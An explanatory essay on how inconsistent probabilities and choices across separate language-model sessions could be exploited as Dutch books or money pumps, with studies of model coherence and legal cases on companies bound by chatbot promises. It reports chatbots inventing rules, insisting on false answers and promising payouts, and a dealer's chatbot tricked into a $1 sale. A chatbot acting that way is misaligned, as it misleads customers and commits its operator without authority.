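The plan works in theory if all the sessions draw on one account. The total then falls every time, no session has the information to explain why, and the trader can raise the stakes. But a system with one account can also keep one list of the prices it has quoted. Adding that list to every prompt would give each session the information that made the casino's profit disappear in the single conversation. Goldstein accepts that a model can choose consistently when it sees its earlier answers. He therefore suggests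 that short conversations may be safer, noting that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones had turned threatening. However, AIs that control large parts of the economy would presumably control their own records too. The defenders would have to stop the AIs from sharing records between sessions while keeping their money in one account, and AIs that outperform people at every job would probably notice.

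### Whether models' choices do go in circles

The mechanism Goldstein describes leaves a recognisable trace. Researchers commonly use two tests on choices that vary from one trial to the next. The single-ranking test says that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time. The mixture test asks whether the choices could come from drawing a consistent ranking at random each time. For any three options it requires that

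$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1$$

Goldstein's imagined model fails the first test because it picks A over C only 40 per cent of the time. It passes the second, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If real models work as he says, many of them should also fail the first test and pass the second.

The first results, by contrast, showed few substantial failures of transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between pairs of gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of 5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of 4.75. They ran 60,000 trials, with nothing carried over between them. In 600 statistical tests they found 11 substantial failures, ten on the mixture test and one on the single-ranking test. All 11 came from versions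 that Meta had trained further for conversation or for following instructions, and seven came from one small model. Six of them occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model that chose at random with equal probability on every question would satisfy both conditions. The models are also old, and they could use only a single token, a word or piece of a word, for each answer.

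More recent models have done worse on moral questions. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or fairness. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model instead of estimating them from repeated trials. Of 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, so the other 24 each contained at least one cycle. Only 13 passed the mixture test. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

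Cycles are common in these choices, but Goldstein's explanation doesn't fit well, since most sets could not have come from any mixture of consistent rankings. The order of the two descriptions was part of the problem. Swapping them changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in one of Grok's sets it moved a principle from the most serious to the second least serious. A trader who can choose how to word an offer would find this order effect more useful than any settled cycle.

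Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach a conclusion much closer to Goldstein's. They asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that several consistent rankings often predicted a model's further choices better than one ranking with random errors, though one ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. They call this picture a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that models behave as if they contained such rankings.

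The two papers disagree less than it appears. A mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking and still not fit them exactly, and Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit. Chawla and colleagues also tested for inconsistency with a stricter standard than the single-ranking test. Under their standard, a model that picks A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time must pick A over C at least as often. If it does so only 70 per cent of the time, it fails, even though its usual choices don't form a circle. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models passed both tests, but in most cases the resulting ranking matched none of the individual sets. A trader deals with individual sessions, so consistency on average does not protect whoever pays for them.

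In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for cycles by improving one option step by step. Their scales had seven levels, for instance from a faint flicker of contentment to the greatest happiness someone has ever felt. Models put pairs of levels in the right order 97.3 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared every level with a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life, and checked whether the model chose the happiness more often as it became more intense. On average, the models' choices rose steadily, as they should, only 59.5 per cent of the time. This test is stricter than a test for cycles, because a drop produces a true cycle only if it takes the model from mostly choosing the happiness to mostly choosing the alligator. The published example also had only 20 trials per level, so a small drop could occur by chance.

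Reasoning before answering seems to help. Ajayi and colleagues found that it generally raised a model's score. According to Andrews, Tak, Banayeeanzade, Bolourani and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models widely violated the axioms of expected utility theory, but far less when they used more reasoning. Wasson and colleagues tested their models without reasoning. The subject matter makes a difference too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choosing between risky investments rarely produced cycles, even when the researchers presented each set of options separately. A trader trying to exploit a model would probably do better by asking for quick answers to unfamiliar comparisons than by offering a choice of investments.

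Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) went further and constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models, showing that the models' inconsistencies were directly exploitable. They also proposed correcting the models' answers afterwards. Someone would have to collect the answers from all the sessions and change them before anybody trades, so whoever runs the correction would decide on the whole package. None of the tests of cyclic choice measures how much money is at stake, but *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) does so for probability forecasts.

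## Stock forecasts from separate sessions

*Dutch Books for Language Models*, by Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, uses prices from 15 real models, whereas Goldstein's casino used prices from an imaginary one. Andrews and Sarkar asked the models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, how likely a stock was to rise or fall by certain amounts on the next trading day. They put each question in a separate session, as if each came from a different user. They then calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

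The questions cover two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 "stock-days". The model sees the stock's last 60 daily returns but not the company's name. Andrews and Sarkar express returns in standard deviations, so a return of 1 is a rise of roughly the usual size for that stock. They divide returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges form 16 combinations. Excluding the empty one and the one with all four ranges leaves 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1".

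They collected 365,100 answers, of which 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. They concentrated on it because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. OpenAI had also released it before the first date in the sample, so it could not have learned in training how the stocks later performed.

### Arbitrage profit

Since a trader can enlarge any Dutch book by raising the stakes, Andrews and Sarkar limit his stakes to 1 in total. The arbitrage profit is the most he can guarantee within that limit:

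$$\text{arbitrage profit} = \max_{|b_1| + \dots + |b_n| \le 1} \; \min_{\text{outcomes}} \; \left[ b_1(x_1 - p_1) + \dots + b_n(x_n - p_n) \right]$$

This is the earlier Dutch book sum from the trader's side, with the model's probabilities as p. His stake b is the amount the ticket pays out, positive if he buys the ticket and negative if he sells it. He looks for the set of bets with the best worst-case outcome.

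In one unusually incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The last figure should equal the sum of the other two, 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrower range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the full range for 0.2722. He pays out on the full range whatever he collects on a narrower one, so he keeps the difference of 0.0111.

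The arbitrage profit, 0.0111 per unit staked, is also the distance between the model's answers and the nearest coherent probabilities. If we raise both parts and lower the whole by a third of the gap, which is 0.0111, the parts add up to the whole. Any coherent set of probabilities differs from at least one of the model's answers by 0.0111 or more. The profit can't exceed this distance because a trader can't guarantee himself a profit at coherent prices, and moving each price by at most 0.0111 can add no more than 0.0111 per unit staked. By the minimax theorem, a result in game theory, some set of bets always earns the full distance. The preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces the capped sure loss to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and credits the link with distance to De Bona and Finger in 2015.

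A forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. The arbitrage profit used to measure incoherence also depends on which events the forecaster is asked about, since adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it.

### How incoherent the models were

GPT-OSS-120B had a mean arbitrage profit of 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent for each dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on only six, so the worked example above is far from typical. Rounding answers to four decimal places can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain these figures.

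It was the most coherent of the 15 models. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had a mean profit of 0.1994, about a hundred times as high. The profit measures the distance from coherence, so on average at least one of Mistral's 14 probabilities would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with mean Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because a stock's next day is hard to predict. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have smaller errors, and the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). The accuracy scores need some caution, because several of the other models were trained on text written after the sample dates, which may have included some of the outcomes.

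Incoherence grew when the questions were more closely related. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks at once and added events that involved both, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rose. This raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the profit in the basic test. When they kept the number of questions fixed and changed only whether the answers had to add up, the sets that had to add up were more incoherent by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

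### The wording of the question

Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven remarks made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst raised its arbitrage profit about tenfold. The two most harmful were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and an admission of ignorance followed by a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. The second remark accompanied all 14 questions, including questions about opposite events. It may have reduced coherence by pulling the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70 per cent, so that they added up to more than 100 per cent.

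Useful information didn't reliably make the model's forecasts more coherent. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but telling the model to count those returns itself and then apply its judgment made the forecasts much less coherent. Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less coherent.

The model's random choice of words is not the main cause. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and all five answers were identical 95 per cent of the time. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book reduced the profit only modestly. This fits Goldstein's claim that a model's answers can conflict without any noise. Andrews and Sarkar did not repeat this test on the other models.

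Asking about all 14 events in a single query removed almost all of the incoherence, and the arbitrage profit fell to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing events with little logical connection made the forecasts worse.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports a similar contrast for political and economic questions. The researchers tested three models on 30 scenarios each. Some paired an event with its opposite, some asked about a series of rising thresholds, and some worded the same question in two ways. When the questions came in separate conversations, the answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and type of scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan at 3 per cent, and the chance that the death toll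 would "reach four figures" at 10 per cent. Within one conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 per cent, and Gemma 4 failed in one scenario out of 30. These rates count every contradiction equally, however small, so they show how common the problem is but not how much it could cost. The researchers think the models know the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs for separate conversations to draw on.

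### A user who buys the whole and sells the parts

Nobody lost money in the stock experiment. Andrews and Sarkar point out that the forecasts are not tradable, so the "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. Somebody would have to stake money on the answers for there to be a loss.

Suppose a user asks for the three probabilities in the example in three separate sessions and treats the answers as fair prices for tickets that pay 1. A trader sells her the ticket on the whole range and buys a ticket on each part from her.

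| Return | Sells "−1 to 0" for 0.4000 | Sells "0 to 1" for 0.3833 | Buys "−1 to 1" for 0.8167 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | −0.6000 | +0.3833 | +0.1833 | −0.0334 |
| Between 0 and 1 | +0.4000 | −0.6167 | +0.1833 | −0.0334 |
| Anything else | +0.4000 | +0.3833 | −0.8167 | −0.0334 |

She is certain to lose 0.0334, or $3.34 if each ticket pays $100. The loss is three times the arbitrage profit because she staked three units. She agreed to each trade, paid with her own money, had all three answers on her screen, and would rather have kept the $3.34. She therefore bears the loss, although the model made the mistake. She could have avoided it by adding two numbers before she traded. Rabinowicz claims this protection for people who decide on a whole package.

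But the sure loss depends on the trader. If she takes the same probabilities to an exchange whose prices are coherent, no combination of bets there can lose money in every outcome, before fees. Suppose the exchange quotes 0.41 and 0.39 for the parts and 0.80 for the whole. She thinks both parts are overpriced and the whole is underpriced, so she sells the parts for 0.80 in total and buys the whole for 0.80. The trades cancel out, and she loses only the fees.

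An investor who relies on forecasts from separate sessions could lose money to a trader who knows what the model told her and sets his prices to match. He may be able to find out easily by asking the model the same questions, since GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This would be harder if her prompts included irrelevant details he didn't know about, such as a mention of her coffee.

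### Three users

The three middle columns of the table could also belong to three different users, each of whom asked the model a single question and bets once. One sells the ticket on the lower part, another sells the ticket on the upper part, and the third buys the ticket on the whole. None of them is sure to lose. Whatever the stock does, two of them finish ahead and one behind, while the trader still collects 0.0334. The users are in the same position as Ann and Bob.

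At least one of the three users still got bad advice. Under any coherent probabilities, the three bets together are worth −0.0334, so at least one bet is worth −0.0111 or less to the person who made it. If the model was right about both parts, the buyer of the whole overpaid by the full 0.0334. We can't tell which user was badly advised without knowing the right probabilities. That user's complaint would be that the forecast was wrong, which would be true even if the model had never spoken to the other two.

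Something similar happens with real money on Polymarket, an exchange where people trade tickets on future events. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about 40 million dollars from inconsistent prices in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Sometimes a trader could buy a ticket on every possible outcome for a total of less than the 1 dollar that one of them was certain to pay. Sometimes the prices in two related markets were inconsistent, such as one on who would win a football match and another on the margin of victory.

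Polymarket matches orders from its users rather than setting these prices itself, so inconsistencies arise when separate people offer prices that don't fit together. The 40 million dollars therefore came from many accounts, and most of those who paid had made an ordinary bet that might have won. The traders' profit was not quite certain either, because they had to place their orders one by one, and a later order could fail after an earlier one had gone through.

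### An operator that posts the prices

The result changes if a company runs a betting service that posts the model's probabilities as prices and promises to buy or sell at them. A trader, or three customers who have never met, can buy both parts from the company and sell it the whole. The last column of the table then shows the company's account, which is certain to lose 0.0334. The trader can repeat these trades, so he will raise his stakes until the company changes its prices or limits his bets.

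Dragonevskiy writes that a trader who exploits different prices for the same question takes his profit "from the deployed system". He adds that it doesn't matter why the prices differ. A model may reasonably respond to a question's style, because in its training text, style is evidence of what the writer believes. But a system has no money of its own, so in this example the profit comes from the operator. The instances set the prices, but the operator promised to honour them, holds the account, can keep a record of every session, and cares about the total.

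The operator also has better defences than a user. It can ask about all 14 events in one query before it posts anything, or check the answers against each other. It can also charge a margin. If it sells each ticket for m more than the model's probability and buys for m less, the trader's profit on the three tickets falls from 0.0334 to 0.0334 − 3m, which is zero when m is 0.0111, the arbitrage profit. Dragonevskiy restates Peter Walley's 1991 result that a range of prices for each event avoids a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits inside the ranges. The arbitrage profit is therefore the smallest uniform margin that protects the operator from a sure loss.

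*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) reports that the gap between buying and selling prices on prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents on a ticket that pays a dollar, or 1 to 2.5 cents on each side of the midpoint. On about 94 of the 100 stock-days, a margin of 1 cent would have protected an operator using GPT-OSS-120B. That margin might not be enough if the operator let customers add remarks to the question or took bets on several stocks together. An operator using Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents on an average day, and few people would trade at such prices.

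In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure incoherence by treating a model's forecasts as the opening prices of an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it as people trade. A trader who moves an event's price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Because every trade moves the price, the trader's profit is limited even without a cap on stakes.

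Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. If the event happens, he loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, he gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. His profit is about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

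This measure penalizes inconsistency in extreme forecasts more heavily than the arbitrage profit does. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite also have a sum that is off by 0.10, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05 for both pairs. But the market maker would lose about 0.057 on the second pair, nearly six times as much as on the first. That seems right for a company selling long-odds tickets, since a 1-cent ticket that should cost 6 cents is a far worse mistake than a 50-cent ticket that should cost 55.

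Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks of this kind to models from 2024, asking each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, which they considered one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the check on an event and its opposite 58 per cent of the time on questions from forecasting websites. As in the stock experiment, models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the overall market-maker measure and the Brier score was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for questions based on news articles. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge correlated with the Brier score nearly as strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38, so part of the connection is that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

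They also tried to repair the forecasts with a method called ArbitrageForecaster. Before answering a question, it asks the model several related questions, works out the consistent prices that a trader would move the model's forecasts to, and gives the corrected price as its answer. This made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and it did not reliably improve accuracy.

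Moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always improves their total Brier score, as it did for Ann and Bob, but the gain can be tiny, which may help explain the lack of improvement. For the three stock probabilities, the total gain is 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004. The forecast that a particular user asked for may also get worse, as Ann's did.

Repairing inconsistencies within each session also does not make the sessions agree. Suppose a model gives three wordings of one question probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A session that receives the first wording compares it with the second and answers about 0.55. A session that receives the second compares it with the third and answers about 0.65. The two customers' prices still differ by 0.10. To close the gap, the operator would have to make both sessions use the same set of related questions or the same stored answer.

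### Models that trade with real money

Zhang and colleagues gave six models 10,000 dollars each in real money to trade on the American exchange Kalshi from January to March 2026. All six lost money, with returns from −16.0 to −30.8 per cent. The same models lost only 1.1 per cent on average in a month on Polymarket, though one of them never placed a trade there.

In this test, each model's separate decisions all drew on one account. Each model traded every 15 to 45 minutes. Each time, it received its balance, open bets and recent results, and could read notes it had saved earlier. It could not borrow or move money to another model's account, so whoever put up the 10,000 dollars bore the total gain or loss.

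These losses are not evidence of Dutch books, because a perfectly coherent forecaster could have lost just as much by being wrong or by paying the gap between buying and selling prices too often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to how often each model's first bet on a market was right and how well the model followed up on those correct bets.

A forecast also doesn't determine a trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed one archive of a model's Polymarket forecasts under five trading rules. Staking 10 dollars on every bet that looked favourable lost 10.7 per cent. Staking more on the bets that looked best lost 55.5 per cent, because the model was sometimes confidently wrong. The paper's own system, Raven-Agent, which rejects doubtful bets and limits its stakes, gained 15.9 per cent on the same forecasts. The replay covers only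 a few dozen trades, and Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary. On a live account, Raven-Agent had made 53.92 dollars over 20 predictions.

Raven-Agent's limits are ordinary program code, which the model cannot override. Wang and colleagues chose this design partly because the models in *Prediction Arena* often didn't follow advice about risk in their prompts, while the limits in the software held. One limit caps the total money at risk on all contracts about the same event. It applies to related bets together, even when the model priced them one at a time, though it doesn't make the forecasts coherent.

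## A chatbot's promise and the airline that had to honour it

A betting service that posts a model's probabilities and promises to trade at them has agreed to bear the loss. A company that puts a chatbot on its website may not have agreed to this, and may object when a customer asks it to honour what the chatbot said. Whether the company has to pay is then a legal question. The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

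### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out claims after the trip.

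Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a ticket out for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a ticket back for 845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about 380 each way, but there is no evidence that they discussed late claims. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem, but the airline still didn't pay.

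Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The claimant has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care and carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt this duty and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong, and Air Canada did not explain why customers should have to check one against the other.

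Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website, and the airline responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but it did not submit the relevant part, so Rivers found this defence unproven.

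He awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, which was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what both tickets would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest of 36.14 and tribunal fees of 125 brought the total to 812.02. (The two tickets add up to 1,640.36 dollars, but Rivers used 1,630.36, so the award seems to be 10 dollars short.)

### One account for two answers

The chatbot's reply and the web page contradicted each other, as two sessions with a model can. Air Canada wanted to be responsible only for the web page, but Rivers held it responsible for both. He therefore didn't need to decide whether the chatbot believed what it wrote or had any stake in the outcome, or even to know how it worked, which Air Canada didn't tell him. The decision doesn't mention language models. A company that is responsible for both its web pages and its chatbot would presumably also be responsible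 for two sessions with the same chatbot.

Moffatt's screenshot was the evidence of what the chatbot had written, so customers who want to hold a company to a chatbot's words should keep a copy.

The airline's loss came from one false promise, not a money pump, which needs two conflicting commitments and someone who can take advantage of both. Moffatt bought two tickets relying on that promise, and the airline had to give a discount that it offers to people who apply in time. Rivers could have reached the same result if the web page had not mentioned late claims at all.

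Rivers awarded damages for misrepresentation rather than enforcing the promise. Such damages put the customer where they would have been without the false statement. Rivers measured them as the price paid minus the market value, and he took the bereavement fare as the market value, so the award was about what the chatbot had promised. Damages for misrepresentation can differ from the promised amount, as the voucher example below shows.

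The decision also carries limited legal weight. On a mailing list for legal scholars, Steve Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman (2024) called it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. According to Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026), the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales, but they would probably approach a similar dispute in the same way.

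### How a session's words can bind the operator

Misrepresentation is a convenient claim for customers because it doesn't require the chatbot to have any power to make contracts. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains that a chatbot's statement may mislead a customer who reasonably relied on it even if it doesn't change the contract. In Australia, a regulator can also act. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* notes that a retailer may face penalties for misleading conduct if its chatbot promises too much on refunds or discounts.

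Agency law looks like a more natural fit, although it was made for people. An employee can commit a company if the company has authorised them to, or if its own conduct leads customers to reasonably think it has (apparent authority). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports that there seems to be a consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that software doesn't become a legal agent by behaving like one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) would rely less on apparent authority and give AI agents credentials that others can check.

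American law has a more direct rule, which treats the software as a tool. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person's review, and the agent's actions bind whoever uses it. The official comments attribute a record to the person who operates or programs the machine, never to the machine. Section 14, which the Michigan Legislature enacted in 2000, allows an individual to form a contract by interacting with an electronic agent. The drafters had in mind programs that could only follow preset instructions, but they foresaw machines that learn from experience and expected courts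 to adapt the definition.

The rule also applies to customers who use their own software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the reverse of the Air Canada case, in which a customer's AI agent agrees to something that the customer later disowns. If many sessions of that agent spend from the customer's account, a shop could profit from their contradictions at the customer's expense.

### What can stop a promise from binding

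In June 2025 a man in China asked an AI app about university admissions, and it gave him the address of a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. According to City News Service, it also advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. According to the Shanghai-based magazine Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal standing of its own and so cannot make binding declarations, and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company.

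The two rulings agree that a chatbot is not a legal person, but Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the company's, while the Hangzhou ruling found that the promise bound no one. The facts explain part of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares on the airline's own website, whereas the Chinese app offered to pay a penalty unrelated to the service. The man had also lost little by relying on the promise, since he bought nothing because of it. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, says that Chinese courts will hold a provider liable for wrong answers only if it is at fault, and that clear warnings to users are an important part of the provider's defence.

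Whether disclaimers work elsewhere is less clear. Legal 500 lists which warnings will be effective among the questions that courts have yet to settle. A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes may not help a company much if the chatbot gives a customer a precise answer about the company's own prices.

Companies also argue that the chatbot lacked authority. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto, a car dealer, whether it would buy back the car he had bought there in 2023. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered him 27,162.79 Canadian dollars by text message, exactly what he still owed on his loan. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that an employee then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that it had made a mistake, and that the real offer was 20,000 dollars. The sales manager said the dealer had never programmed Quinn to negotiate, only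 to pass on offers from staff. The dealer honoured the higher figure after the broadcaster CBC asked about it, so no court ruled on the argument. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. Giacomelli couldn't easily have known this, because the figure was plausible and Quinn had a human name.

A customer who knows the chatbot is wrong can expect less protection. Jalopnik contrasts the case with that of someone who tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell him a Tahoe, a large SUV, for 1 dollar. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, for countries to enact if they wish, generally attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article,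 the other party cannot rely on an action if the person using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that they did not expect it. The American act leaves errors by the system itself to the ordinary law of mistake, but gives individuals who make a mistake while dealing with a machine a special right to undo it if the machine gave them no chance to correct it.

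Mistakes are easier to deal with when a chatbot describes terms as less generous than they are. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes programming software, told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the bot had invented the rule and that a founder of the company publicly withdrew it. Nobody objected to the withdrawal, because the real terms were more generous.

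From 1 January 2027, a new Californian rule will require businesses to try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customers could then check what the chatbot told them, which may catch some wrong promises early, but the rule doesn't settle whether businesses must honour those promises.

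### A voucher that goes round

In this invented example, a shop sells vouchers worth 100 in merchandise. A customer starts with 100 in cash. In one session, the shop's chatbot sells the customer a voucher for 80. In another, it agrees to buy the voucher back for 90.

| Step | Customer's cash | Vouchers the customer holds | Shop's gain or loss in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys for 80 in session 1 | 20 | 1 | +80 |
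| Sells for 90 in session 2 | 110 | 0 | −10 |
| Buys for 80 in session 3 | 30 | 1 | +70 |
| Sells for 90 in session 4 | 120 | 0 | −20 |

After each round the shop has its voucher back and 10 less in cash, just as the job candidate ended up with his original contract and less money. The customer can repeat this for as long as the chatbot keeps quoting these prices, and never needs more than 80.

The pump works only if the shop must honour both commitments. If it must honour only the sale, the customer has bought a voucher for 80 and the shop has made an ordinary discounted sale. If it must honour only the buy-back, the customer needs a voucher from somewhere else. Someone who paid the full 100 for one at the till would get 90 back, and the shop would gain 10.

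The customer also has to hold the voucher. If one person buys it for 80 and the shop promises 90 to another who has none, the shop loses nothing unless the two trade. If the first sells the voucher to the second for 85, each makes 5 and the shop loses 10. Giacomelli had a car to sell back, but BMW Toronto was not offering him the same car again for 20,000. If it had been, he could have sold the car for 27,162.79, bought it back, and kept 7,162.79.

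How much the customer can recover depends on the kind of claim. Suppose the chatbot promises that the shop will buy back a voucher for 90, the customer pays 80 for it because of that promise, and the shop then refuses to buy it back. A claim like Moffatt's would probably recover nothing, since the voucher is worth at least the 80 the customer paid. To collect the other 10, the customer has to show that the chatbot's promise was a contract. The American act makes this possible, but the shop can argue that the promise was a mistake and that the customer had reason to know it.

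This argument is weak in the first round, when a customer might think 90 for a 100 voucher is a fair offer, but strong by the tenth. But under UNCITRAL's optional article, the shop must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the chatbot's offer, which becomes harder once it has nine earlier losses on record. If its software pays out automatically, the shop loses the 10 first and must take legal action to recover it.

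The shop can lose money without any AI persisting between steps. The two rounds in the table involve four instances, and none needs to know about the others. The shop could switch to a different model between sessions, or replace the first session with a printed price list, and it would still lose 10 a round. Only the shop's account and the voucher last from one step to the next. Unlike the model that ran a shop in an experiment by Anthropic, none of the instances can see the running total, so somebody at the company has to notice that the money is disappearing. The company can then set both prices in its software, where no conversation can change them. BMW Toronto chose a simpler remedy and now has only its human staff make buy-back offers.

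## A shop run by an AI model with one balance

The voucher shop is invented, but in 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a real shop with a single balance. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run small businesses. *Project Vend*, published that June, covers about a month of trading in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets on top of it, and an iPad where customers paid.

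The shopkeeper, which Anthropic called Claudius, was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that ran for weeks. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder, and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. According to its instructions, Claudius owned the business, was supposed to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

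The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius had tools for saving notes, such as the current balance and expected cash flow. Claudius's conversations could therefore affect one another, unlike the separate sessions in the earlier cases. But a decision carried over to the next conversation only if it was still in the model's recent text, or if Claudius had written it down and looked it up.

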